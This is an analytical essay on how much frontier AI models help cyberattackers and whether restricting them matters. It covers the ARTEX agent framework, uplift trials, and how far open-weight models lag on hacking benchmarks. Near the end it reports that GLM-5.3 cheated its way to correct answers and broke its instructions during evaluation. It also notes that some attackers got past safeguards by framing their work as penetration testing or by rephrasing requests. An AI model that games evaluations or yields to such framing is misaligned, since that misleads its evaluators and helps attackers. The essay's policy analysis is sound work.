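At the researchers' salary rate, the average weaponisation cost equals about five months of one expert's work. If each phase takes its average share of an attack's cost, halving the cost of weaponisation would cut the total by 18%, while halving that of installation would cut it by less than 2%. Even if AI made weaponisation free, 64% of the cost would remain. An attacker with a fixed budget could then afford only about 56% more attacks, and the next most expensive phase would become the limit.

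The large figure for actions on objectives comes mostly from SolarWinds, the 2020 espionage campaign that reached many organisations through one software supplier. Without that case the average drops to $16,500. Presumably the spies had so many victims that most of their work came after they had broken in.

These estimates came from only one or two people per attack, all of them from one company, and a criminal's time costs much less than a Google engineer's. The thirteen attacks were also exceptional. In the major data breaches among them, the costs were spread more evenly across the phases, so using AI for any single step would have saved less.

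Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 hacking challenges, and it solved 11. It succeeded 40% of the time at evading detection and attribution, but only 6.25% of the time at developing exploits and dealing with the protections against them. AI was thus worst at some of the most expensive work, and the researchers concluded that it mainly helped attackers work faster and at larger scale. That result is out of date. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes Anthropic's Mythos Preview as approaching the most skilled human researchers at finding and exploiting flaws.

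### Two intrusions compared

How much a restriction hinders a skilled attacker depends on which step takes the most time, as two hypothetical intrusions show. In the first, a criminal buys a working password for a company's remote-access system. Testing it takes 2 hours, exploring the network and gaining administrator permissions takes 20, and copying out the files takes 18. The criminal then spends 60 hours searching the files for medical records, contracts and anything else that would make the company pay. The whole job takes 100 hours.

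A model could help very little with access, which the criminal has already bought. But if it cut the sorting from 60 hours to 6, the job would take 46 hours, almost seven working days less. Restricting a frontier model would probably not remove much of that saving, since cheaper models can easily read documents and pick out the valuable ones.

Sorting through stolen access is a burden for attackers who compromise many organisations. The DFIR Report's *Bissa scanner exposed* (2026) describes an AI-assisted operation that exploited a disclosed flaw called React2Shell and logged more than 900 confirmed compromises. It collected credentials for cloud services, payment platforms, databases and AI providers. The operator also had scripts to test these credentials and identify which accounts and victims were worth pursuing.

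In the second intrusion, the target patches promptly, requires multi-factor authentication and exposes only a well-maintained gateway to the internet. No broker is selling access to it. The attacker has to find a new flaw in the gateway and build a reliable exploit, which takes one expert 20 weeks. The rest of the operation takes 4 weeks. A model that did the rest instantly would still leave 20 weeks of research, but one that cut the research to 5 weeks would shorten the operation from 24 weeks to 9.

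For some attackers, the model would also determine whether the second intrusion happens. RAND estimates that most OC2 operations would fail at the gateway without help, while a state service that already had a suitable exploit could skip the research. The claim that skilled attackers can already break in is therefore fairly strong for an attacker with a stolen password or a state with a supply of exploits, but weak for a lone professional facing a well-defended target. The second intrusion is also where the gap between a frontier model and its substitutes is likely to matter, because finding a new flaw in hardened software is much harder than sorting files.

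### ARTEX and the removal of a public tool

Free agent frameworks are now commodity tools, like Metasploit. The one that spread fastest is ARTEX, which a Chinese-speaking developer called Autumn-27 published on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026. Cox (2026) explains in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* that the operator connects a model from Anthropic, DeepSeek or another company, and ARTEX creates agents that specialise in different hacking tasks. The operator states a goal in ordinary language and the agents turn it into commands.

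Attackers were using ARTEX by August. *ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework Advisory* (gHale, 2026) summarises an FBI notice that describes intrusions going from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours. Intruders took personal information on about 67,000 people in attacks on South Korean financial institutions. Another campaign compromised a cloud backup service from the software company ConnectWise and opened a way into more than 2,250 of its customers' systems.

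On 8 October, Autumn-27 removed ARTEX from GitHub. The developer condemned the attacks in a statement and said ARTEX would become closed-source. An English translation appeared on GitHub the same day, and by 24 November users had made more than 6,900 copies of it there.

The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports research published by the security company Intezer. The researchers counted ARTEX consoles, the web pages from which operators run the tool, that were visible on the internet. They found 8,427 between 1 June and 24 November, of which 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the removal. The number of new consoles rose from fewer than ten a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week after the removal.

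There are certainly fewer attackers than consoles counted. The researchers counted internet addresses, so a console that moved to a new server counted twice, and many consoles belonged to security researchers and authorised testers. Half stayed reachable for no more than about 8 days, and around 4,200 were online in the last week of the count. Two tallies from early November were lower, probably because they recorded only the consoles online at one time. The FBI notice mentions more than 1,600, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* gives over 1,400. All three counts would miss consoles hidden behind firewalls.

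The count shows that ARTEX spread despite the removal, but not whether the removal slowed it, since nobody knows how many consoles there would have been otherwise. ARTEX also became famous in the same weeks, and that kind of publicity attracts defenders, curious people and criminals. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) warned about it on 30 October, and the FBI notice followed on 13 November.

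Something similar happened to CyberStrikeAI, another framework that attackers had abused. The security company ThreatBook discontinued the open-source version, but independent copies remained available, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026). A developer can stop improving and offering a program but cannot disable copies that people have already downloaded.

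By contrast, users of a hosted model never receive a copy of it. Every request goes to the developer's servers, so closing an account or withdrawing the model cuts off access immediately and leaves no working copies behind, unless somebody has stolen the model. ARTEX contains no model of its own, so its operator has to connect a hosted model or one they run privately. If Anthropic blocks an operator who connected Claude, their ARTEX console stops working until they connect another model.

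Many operators were already using other models. Chinese models were the most common on the attackers' consoles that investigators examined, especially DeepSeek's inexpensive Flash models. The FBI notice attributes their popularity to their balance of ability and cost, and to their lack of visible safeguards when the user describes the work as penetration testing. ARTEX therefore remains usable when a frontier model is blocked, and how much the operator loses depends on the task, as in the two invented intrusions.

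### Breaking in once and breaking in fifty times

Defenders of restrictions can reply that an attacker who can break into any one company may still lack the labour to break into fifty. At 100 hours each, fifty intrusions like the first example would take one person two and a half years, working 2,000 hours a year. With a model to sort the files, they would take about fourteen months. If an agent also handled the work inside the network, and each intrusion needed only five hours of supervision, all fifty would take about six weeks.

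Faster work also wastes less of the access on sale, much of which would expire before one person could use it.

People who hack for a living also describe time as a constraint. In *we built a hackbot* (2026), bug bounty hunters, who are paid for reporting flaws, say their most important decision is how to spend their time. They can study one application for days, or spend weeks building software that checks many. From Claude 4.6 onwards, their agents began to find real flaws independently when pointed at a target. The hunters could already find such flaws themselves, so the agents saved them time. They are enthusiastic about their own tool, but they have little reason to exaggerate how scarce their time was before.

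Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They found that 69% used Claude to develop tools, mostly malware, while only 6.5% used it for lateral movement. In related work by Verizon and Anthropic, fewer than 2.5% of AI-assisted actions involved uncommon techniques, according to TechTarget. This is reasonable evidence that AI rarely gives attackers new abilities, but they still used Claude for work they could have done in other ways, presumably because it was quicker.

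The attacker with the highest risk score in the study used an agent to run ordinary open-source penetration-testing tools in an espionage campaign. The campaign involved 30 techniques, fewer than some low-risk accounts used. Guru and colleagues attribute the high score to the agent chaining steps together without a person directing each one. The score is Anthropic's own measure of concern, and the study covers only attackers the company detected, so it can't show how common such operations are.

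An agent can stretch one person's labour only so far. In *ARTEX, go hack yourself*, Kevin Joensen (2026) ran the agent ARTEX with the open-weight model GLM-5.3 against his own company's domain. He had planted an address record there that pointed back to whatever machine was reading it. ARTEX followed the record and began attacking itself, and Joensen used this to run his own code on the console. An experienced operator might have noticed, but watching the agent takes up the time it was supposed to save. ARTEX is also noisy, and the FBI expects its traffic to set off alarms, though an intrusion may be over before defenders can respond.

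Before AI, attackers could get more labour by recruiting, and a leading state-sponsored group may have a hundred people. But recruits want a share of the proceeds, and any of them may be incompetent or talk to the police. The FBI notice therefore stresses small groups, which can now run many intrusions at once. Arete's *Threat actor leverages AI to breach FortiGate devices* reports that in a campaign against a common brand of firewall, AI made the attacker more efficient at scale but did not replace technical skill.

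AI saves skilled attackers enough labour to matter, at least when they work in small crews with more potential victims than time. This does not by itself justify restricting frontier models. ARTEX operators already give much of the repetitive work in an ordinary intrusion to cheap Chinese models, and they could keep doing so if Claude or GPT were restricted. A restriction can only deprive attackers of help with work that those cheaper models do badly, such as finding new flaws or keeping a long operation on course without supervision.

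## How much AI helps people of different skill

How much labour a model saves depends partly on the user's skill. A common view is that AI helps novices most, because experts already know much of what a model would tell them. In that case, restrictions mainly hold back novices, as the critics believe. The opposing view is that experts gain most, because they know what to ask for and notice when an answer is wrong. Restrictions could then take the most away from attackers who are already dangerous.

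To find out how much AI helps people, researchers run human uplift studies. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) define these as studies that use randomised controlled trials or similar methods to measure how access to AI affects people's performance. In a randomised trial, randomly chosen participants get access to the model. The groups should otherwise be alike, so a large difference in their results is probably due to the model.

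### The RAND trial

The most direct test of hacking uplift is a trial that UK AISI commissioned from RAND. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes how 157 participants attempted hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026, half of them with access to AI. The participants ranged from novices to people with technical backgrounds, some of whom had worked or trained in cybersecurity. Those with access used the models as chatbots, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

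The challenges formed three complete attack chains, which involved moving through networks, exploiting an operating system, and finding and exploiting software flaws. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 points for technical participants. Novices who completed a challenge were 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants who did were 1.4 times faster. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

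These figures are consistent with skill-levelling, but few of the estimates were statistically significant, so differences of this size could easily have arisen by chance. Aguirre and colleagues therefore describe the evidence of higher uplift among novices as limited.

Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that the model gave people some basic skills, or enough encouragement to keep going, but helped less with the later steps. Skilled attackers have little use for that kind of help. They would gain from "execution" uplift, which was weaker in the trial.

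The model refused at least one request from half of the 78 participants with AI, and 40% of those refused (about 16 people) needed three or more follow-ups. The refusals made participants less efficient, so the restrictions caused some delay. The refusals also mean that the trial compared restricted models with no AI. An attacker who knew how to get past refusals might have gained more, and nobody in the trial used an open-weight substitute, so the results can't show how much AI help an attacker would still have under a restriction.

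### What a null result can mean

A trial may find no significant effect because there is none, or because it had too few participants to detect one. A trial's power is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. With about 78 people in each group and a 50% success rate without AI, a trial has 80% power only if AI raises the success rate by at least about 22 percentage points. A trial of this size will often miss smaller effects.

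The comparison within a skill tier is even weaker. If a tier contained half of the participants, or about 39 in each group, the effect would have to be about 30 points to be detected with the same power, and a true gain of 18 points would be statistically significant only about a third of the time. With a margin of error of roughly 22 points either way, the novices' 18-point gain would be compatible with anything from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 40, and the technical participants' 5-point gain with anything from a loss of 17 to a gain of 27. These ranges overlap so much that the technical participants may have gained more than the novices.

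On the harder chains, almost everyone in both groups failed, so the difference between the groups is close to zero, however useful the model was along the way. This floor effect would disappear if the participants were more skilled or the model were stronger. A 2025 chatbot could not get these participants through a difficult attack, but we can't infer from this how much it would help someone who could already do most of the attack alone.

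The speed comparison may understate how much AI helped, because it includes only people who finished. Suppose ten people finish without AI in an average of two hours. With AI, the same ten finish in one hour, and five less skilled people who would have failed without it finish in three. The average with AI is 1 hour 40 minutes, so AI appears to make people only 1.2 times faster, even though it doubled the speed of everyone who could already do the task.

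Taken at face value, the technical participants' figure of 1.4 times is close to the guess that Cursor's agent made the Aur0ra hackers 30 to 50% faster, but this may be a coincidence. RAND designed the trial to study people below the level of expert hackers, and most of the technical participants were probably not skilled attackers in the sense used here, since nearly all of them failed the harder chains.

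### The same challenges a few months later

*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the RAND team later gave the trial's challenges to newer models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The prompts contained no real knowledge of hacking, and the person supervising mostly dealt with hung processes. Human participants had failed the harder challenges with chatbots and eight hours to work on them.

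This retest had no control group, and the researchers running it knew the challenges could be solved. One model also built on progress that a different model had already made on the target, which saved time and money. Nobody was monitoring the targets or trying to remove the intruder. Even so, the gap between near-universal failure and success on every challenge is too large for these details to explain.

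By the retest, the models were better, and they also worked as agents that ran commands themselves, so a novice no longer had to understand the model's advice and carry it out correctly. The retest can't separate the effects of these two changes. Giving a model more tokens (the units of text it reads and writes) also reduces the need for a skilled operator. UK AISI found that a tenfold increase improved a model's progress through simulated attacks by up to 59% and required no particular technical skill from the operator.

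The newest models in the RAND trial date from August 2025. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports a UK AISI estimate that the hacking tasks frontier models can reliably complete, measured by how long they would take a human expert, double in length every 4.7 months. At that pace, the length would have grown about tenfold by December 2026. The trial's null result therefore applies to the chatbots of 2025 and is very weak evidence about current agents.

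The retest is strong evidence that AI narrows the gap between skilled and unskilled attackers for attacks of this difficulty. Anyone able to install Claude Code could get a result that nearly every participant had been unable to get. A skilled attacker could presumably have completed such attacks without AI, so using it would only save them time.

### Studies with experienced people

Few controlled studies have measured how much AI helps experts. The best one looks at reverse engineering, working out what a program does from its compiled form, without the source code. An attacker needs this skill to find a new flaw in a commercial product such as the gateway in the hypothetical intrusion described earlier.

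Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026), in *Decompiling the Synergy*, recruited 24 self-described experts, with six years of experience on average, and 24 self-described novices, with two. These novices therefore had some training, and more than RAND's novices had. Each participant analysed two programs of similar difficulty, using AI help on one of them, chosen at random. The researchers scored the participants' written explanations against a list of points and divided the score by the time taken.

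With AI, the less experienced group's rate of understanding rose by about 98%, to a level statistically indistinguishable from the experts', while the experts' rate barely changed. The models correctly named functions containing standard algorithms 85% of the time, compared with 66% for humans. But experts could often recognise these algorithms themselves, and the models sometimes misled them by reporting flaws that did not exist.

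This is the clearest support for levelling from any controlled study of security work, but it is old. Basque and colleagues ran the experiment in 2024 and 2025 with models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Participants mainly right-clicked on a function to get a summary or a better name for it, whereas an expert with a modern agent would give the agent the whole program.

Some of the same researchers later gave the same two programs to nine models working alone, five times each, and scored the results out of seven (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026, *Humans vs. Machines*).

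| Who did the analysis | Average score, first program | Average score, second program |
|---|---|---|
| Ten best humans | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Middle 28 humans | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |

The three strongest models matched the ten best humans. They took about 11 minutes per program, while the humans took 75 minutes on the first and 47 on the second. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models in the RAND trial, did worse than the middle group of humans on the first program and about as well on the second.

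An expert who delegates this kind of analysis could save most of an hour each time, a much larger gain than Basque and colleagues found with the older tools. But the two programs were small, with under 500 lines of code each. The agents read large parts of a program at once, and Doria and colleagues calculated that between 2% and 39% of real programs, depending on the type, would not fit in even a very large context window. On bigger software, someone has to decide where to look, and an expert may still help with that.

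Hacking contests have more participants but are less controlled. Most are capture-the-flag competitions, in which players prove they have broken a system by finding hidden text. In NeuroGrid, a contest run by the training company Hack The Box, 120 teams with AI and 958 without it had three days to work on 36 challenges, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Hack The Box's *Stop hiring like it's 2025* reports that teams with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the others overall, but at only 1.7 times the rate among the top 5%. However, the top teams with AI were about four times as fast, while the weaker teams with AI were 12.5% slower, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops.

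These results don't prove that AI gives experts speed and novices ability, which is roughly how Hack The Box interprets them. Some of the narrowing at the top occurs because the number of challenges is fixed. If a strong team without AI solves 20 of 36, a team with AI can solve at most 1.8 times as many. Teams also weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so those that used it may have differed in other ways. If Hack The Box picked the top 5% separately from each group, there were only six elite teams with AI. The company also sells training in using AI. The speed difference at the top is large enough to take seriously, but the exact figure is unreliable.

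### Skill with AI as a separate skill

Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) distinguished two kinds of skill in a study of a smaller contest, *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*. They followed 41 participants in a 24-hour university event and gave them an assistant that ran on Claude models. Beforehand, they asked participants how much they knew about hacking and how many security problems they had solved with AI.

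People with experience in both hacking and AI scored highest. Among those who knew little about hacking but had used AI a good deal, 64% achieved middling or high scores. Among those with neither kind of experience, 85% solved at most one challenge. Two of the three people who knew something about hacking but had little practice with AI also solved at most one. Three people are too few to support a conclusion, but the result is consistent with the chat logs, in which experienced AI users succeeded in 62% of their tasks and inexperienced users in 27%.

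Hacking experts helped the model by telling it what they suspected and passing on the relevant error messages. People with less knowledge often followed a wrong idea for a long time, or repeatedly pasted in the whole problem and hoped for a better answer.

Tang and colleagues found that 91% of refusals went to people with little AI experience, who made up about half of the participants. One participant was refused after asking for a target's social security number. Experienced users worked on the same challenges but mostly phrased their requests in ways that didn't trigger the safeguards. If criminals resemble these students in this respect, those with less chatbot experience will be refused more often. A veteran hacker who has never used a chatbot may then do worse than a teenager who uses one daily, though probably not for long.

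The researchers also ran agents on the same challenges without human help. The best one would have come second in the contest, after running for about four hours at a cost of about $95. Most participants with access to the same models did worse than the models did alone, because the participants' instructions limited the models' performance. This fits poorly with both views of skill, since it suggests that many users would do best on moderately difficult problems by letting the model work alone.

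Studies that compare AI agents with professionals don't measure how much the agents help professionals who use them. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), for example, put the cost of an agent at $18 an hour and a human tester at $60. No published trial appears to have given experienced penetration testers a 2026 agent and compared them with equally experienced testers working without one. Researchers have tested skilled attackers less than any other group, though the argument over restrictions is mostly about them.

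Experts are hard to study in trials because they are expensive and hard to schedule, and a realistic intrusion takes weeks. If half of them succeeded without AI, a simple trial would need about 390 experts in each group to detect a 10-percentage-point change in the success rate with 80% power. Having each expert work both with and without AI, as Basque and colleagues did, would require far fewer people. Measuring how long experts take would also be more informative than measuring whether they succeed, because those who nearly always succeed have little room to improve their success rate.

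### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

Records of real attackers avoid the problem of recruiting volunteers, though they bring others. In their study of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking, Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three parts:

- Threat, up to 35 points, covers the user's intent, technical sophistication and attempts to avoid detection, along with outside intelligence about them.
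- Vulnerability, up to 35 points, covers how far the model could enable the requested harm and how the user reached it. Coding agents and direct programming access score highest, because they can automate actions.
- Impact, up to 30 points, covers actual or potential consequences.

Guru and colleagues conclude that skill is a weak predictor of how much uplift a model might provide. They found a correlation of only 0.28 between technical sophistication and the rest of the score. In a simple linear model, differences in sophistication would account for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. The share of accounts at medium risk or above also rose, from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

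The data don't fully support that conclusion, because the score doesn't account for what the same person would have done without the model. For example, two users might each have Claude Code move through a hospital's network and copy out its records, when one has done this by hand for ten years and the other could never have done it. Leaving sophistication aside, their scores could be identical, even though the model saved the first user some hours and made the attack possible for the second.

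Guru and colleagues explain that they add the score's three parts instead of multiplying them because the score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed. A hypothetical account that scores 30 for threat, 25 for vulnerability and 0 for impact gets a total of 55, whereas multiplying would give it zero. Someone who has written working malware but not yet used it should worry Anthropic, so adding makes sense for deciding which accounts to investigate, but it makes the total a poor measure of harm.

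The skill ratings are also uncertain. Claude rated each user's sophistication from their prompts and use of tools, and may have rated an expert who typed a one-line instruction as a beginner. Such errors usually pull a correlation towards zero, so the true correlation could be well above 0.28.

The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement, 6.5% of the total, averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Such use was the strongest marker of a high score in the study. This is consistent with the idea that the most worrying users let the model act inside a victim's network, but part of the association comes from the scoring, which gives such techniques a high weight.

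Selection bias limits all of these results. The study includes only accounts that Anthropic caught and that had enough detail for the researchers to identify the techniques. The most careful operators may be missing, which would narrow the range of skill and could hide a relationship between skill and risk. Selection could also exaggerate that relationship if Anthropic notices skilled users mainly when they do something spectacular. The rise from 33% to 56% does not necessarily mean that attackers became more dangerous. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed, and any shift towards coding agents would have raised scores because of how the scoring works.

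The study shows that people with modest apparent skill were using Claude for live operations, and that more of them did so in the second half of the year. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that only experts can get serious use out of a frontier model.

### Levelling skills and multiplying experts

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because their supporters tend to measure different things. Studies that measure success on tasks within an expert's reach find that AI narrows the gap between novices and experts, but they would find this even if the model were equally useful to everyone. An expert who already succeeds nine times out of ten can gain at most one more success in ten attempts, while a novice who always fails can gain ten.

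The evidence that AI increases what experts can do comes mainly from speed and from how well people direct the model. The elite teams in NeuroGrid pulled ahead on speed, and hacking knowledge helped the students in Tang and colleagues' contest get more out of the same assistant. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that, according to practitioners, the strongest models work best with a skilled person in control. Lee Klarich, chief product officer of Palo Alto Networks, told Axios that attackers would not face the same learning curve as defenders, because they already know how to exploit software. His company sells protection against such attackers, but his reasoning is plausible.

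The evidence better supports levelling for ordinary attacks on known flaws, where RAND's retest leaves little doubt that current agents can stand in for missing expertise. Restrictions could still matter to skilled attackers, because working even 1.4 times as fast would let them carry out 40% more attacks if they spent all the time saved on attacks. There is hardly any controlled evidence either way for work that experts find difficult, such as finding a new flaw in well-defended software. In NeuroGrid, the advantage of teams with AI peaked at 3.9 times on challenges of medium difficulty and fell to 3.0 times on the hard ones. Three challenges were not solved by any team that used AI. Stronger models have appeared since and may have moved that peak towards harder problems, which would favour experts if choosing the target and judging the results still take experience.

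Novices who succeed with AI have not necessarily learned to hack. CyLab Security Academy's *Skill or Shortcut* (2026), which draws on years of student contests, reports that newcomers now arrive better prepared than any group in six years, but returning students improve at only about half the earlier rate. The students chose whether to come back, so AI may not be the whole explanation. If a provider closes their accounts, an experienced intruder can finish the attack without AI, while a person who got answers from a model without building the skill has little to fall back on.

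## How close the freely downloadable models are

An attacker who can't get help from Claude or GPT can download an open-weight model instead. How much this hinders the attacker depends on how much worse that model is at the task. In 2026 the best open-weight models for hacking came from two Chinese companies, Z.ai (the GLM series) and Moonshot AI (the Kimi series). Researchers who compared these models with frontier models found that they ranged from nearly equal to failing completely, depending mostly on how hard the tasks were.

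### Measuring the lag in months

The most systematic measurement is UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026. Using two kinds of test, the institute found the closed model whose results an open-weight model matched, then counted the months between the two releases.

The first is a set of 70 narrow tasks, each needing a particular skill such as reverse engineering, cryptography or exploiting a web application. A technical person who knows little about security, such as a data analyst, could do 18 of them. Another 25 suit an apprentice with one to three years' experience, 19 suit a practitioner with three to ten years, and eight need an expert with more than ten years. Each model had five attempts at every task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

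The second kind is a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to attack without human help. In the range "The Last Ones", the model starts with access to a company's network and must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, and the researchers compared the average number of steps completed.

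GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the narrow tasks at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On the range, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the best at hacking.

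UK AISI therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The new figure is for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at the time. Someone who chose V4-Pro for its price would have been further behind on long attacks.

The range results are weaker evidence than the narrow-task results, because UK AISI has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks. It is also hard to tell why a model stalls on a range. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then got stuck, either because it lacked a hacking skill or because it couldn't stick to a long plan. The researchers did not tune their setup for the open-weight models, so a skilled attacker who did might get slightly better results from them.

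The open-weight models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On tasks that both models in each pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

All the closed models in these comparisons came out before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which brought unusually large jumps in hacking ability in April 2026. UK AISI warned that its result did not predict how soon open-weight models would repeat those jumps.

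### Kimi K3 and the hardest tasks

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives an early indication of how Moonshot's Kimi K3 compares with the strongest American models. UK AISI and the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model in July, shortly before Moonshot published the weights.

One of their tests was ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, and the model has to turn each flaw into an exploit. Bollwerk's *ExploitBench* describes a ladder of 16 steps for which a model earns credit. The model first has to reach the flawed code and crash the program. On higher steps it gains control over memory, then escapes the enclosure V8 puts around that memory. The top step is arbitrary code execution,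 which means the attacker can run any code on the target.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws taken to arbitrary code execution, of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The 76% average comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3's 32% consists entirely of unfinished exploits. A novice could do nothing with these, but an experienced exploit developer might continue from where the model got stuck and save a lot of time. The institutes tested only the model working alone, so the count of zero finished exploits may understate its usefulness to a skilled attacker.

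AI models had only recently begun to produce complete exploits. In the benchmark's original tests of nine frontier models, Bollwerk reports, the publicly available ones often triggered crashes but could not reliably escape the enclosure. The withheld Mythos Preview reached the top level, a complete exploit, on 18 of the 41 flaws. By this measure, Kimi K3 was more than three months behind Mythos Preview in July, and it was not yet clear when an open-weight model would catch up.

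On the simulated network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one run out of ten. The two best closed models did so in six and seven. With only ten runs, Kimi K3's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Even so, UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it has a way in. The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

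Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found a similar pattern. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, ran Kimi K3 on its own hardware. The model did well on short technical problems, including forged certificates and browser exploits. It was also the first open-weight model to complete one of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios. Among publicly evaluated models, closed ones first did this in early 2026, several months earlier. In Irregular's hardest test suite, which involves looking for flaws in real software, Kimi K3 made progress but produced no verified result.

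### Why the gap grows with difficulty

Small differences in reliability at each step lead to large differences in success over a long attack. Suppose that all 32 steps of The Last Ones are equally hard and that one failure ends the run. A model that succeeds at each step with probability p completes the attack with probability p³². A model that completes one run in ten would then have a p of 93.1%, and one that completes seven in ten would have a p of 98.9%. On a task with only three such steps, the gap would be much smaller, with the two models succeeding 81% and 97% of the time.

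Irregular gives much the same explanation. It thinks open-weight models mostly have the knowledge but are less able to keep a long operation coherent and recover from setbacks. The equal-steps model is too simple, though, because it implies that Kimi K3 should reach step 12 on average. Kimi K3 reached step 17 and still rarely finished, so some of the later steps must be especially hard for it.

Easy tests can also hide a real gap, because the best models all score close to the maximum. According to the research group Epoch AI, this is one reason people at first saw little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Some evaluators had also tested an earlier version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Newer, harder benchmarks showed that the April version of Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits.

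The Decoder suggests another reason for Kimi K3's weakness. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, which means training Kimi K3 on Fable's answers. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would have included plenty of good programming but very little exploit development. If The Decoder is right, restrictions on closed models also slow down the open-weight models that learn from them, a benefit critics leave out of their argument. But this explanation depends on the accusation being true, and Z.ai's next model showed that a developer can quickly improve a model's exploit skills by other means.

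In *Import AI 465*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark attributes the gap to a more general weakness. He writes that open-weight models can look strong on the surface but sometimes cope less well with unfamiliar problems, which people in the industry associate with smaller models. Z.ai's next model is evidence against size as the main cause, at least for exploit development. It was no bigger than GLM-5.2 and had about a quarter as many parameters as Kimi K3, yet it did far better than either.

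### GLM-5.3 and the measurements since August

Z.ai announced that model, GLM-5.3, on 14 August 2026. The company considered it so good at exploiting flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says Z.ai made the model by training GLM-5.2 further, in part by rewarding it for finding security flaws. Z.ai did not intend it to become so much better at exploiting them.

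In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than twice GLM-5.2's score. Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 78.0% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 76.5%. In a month, the gap between the best open-weight model and the frontier on this benchmark shrank from about 44 percentage points to between 22 and 24. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).

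Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3, and Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that it could build complete exploits without human help. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that it came close to Mythos Preview in these tests. Anthropic has reasons to stress the danger, because it competes with Z.ai and had restricted Mythos Preview expecting other models to catch up. But CAISI had already called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

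The scores may overstate hacking skill, because a model can get the right answer by cheating without the testers noticing. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model completed multi-stage attacks in Irregular's tests but broke its instructions in a separate evaluation.

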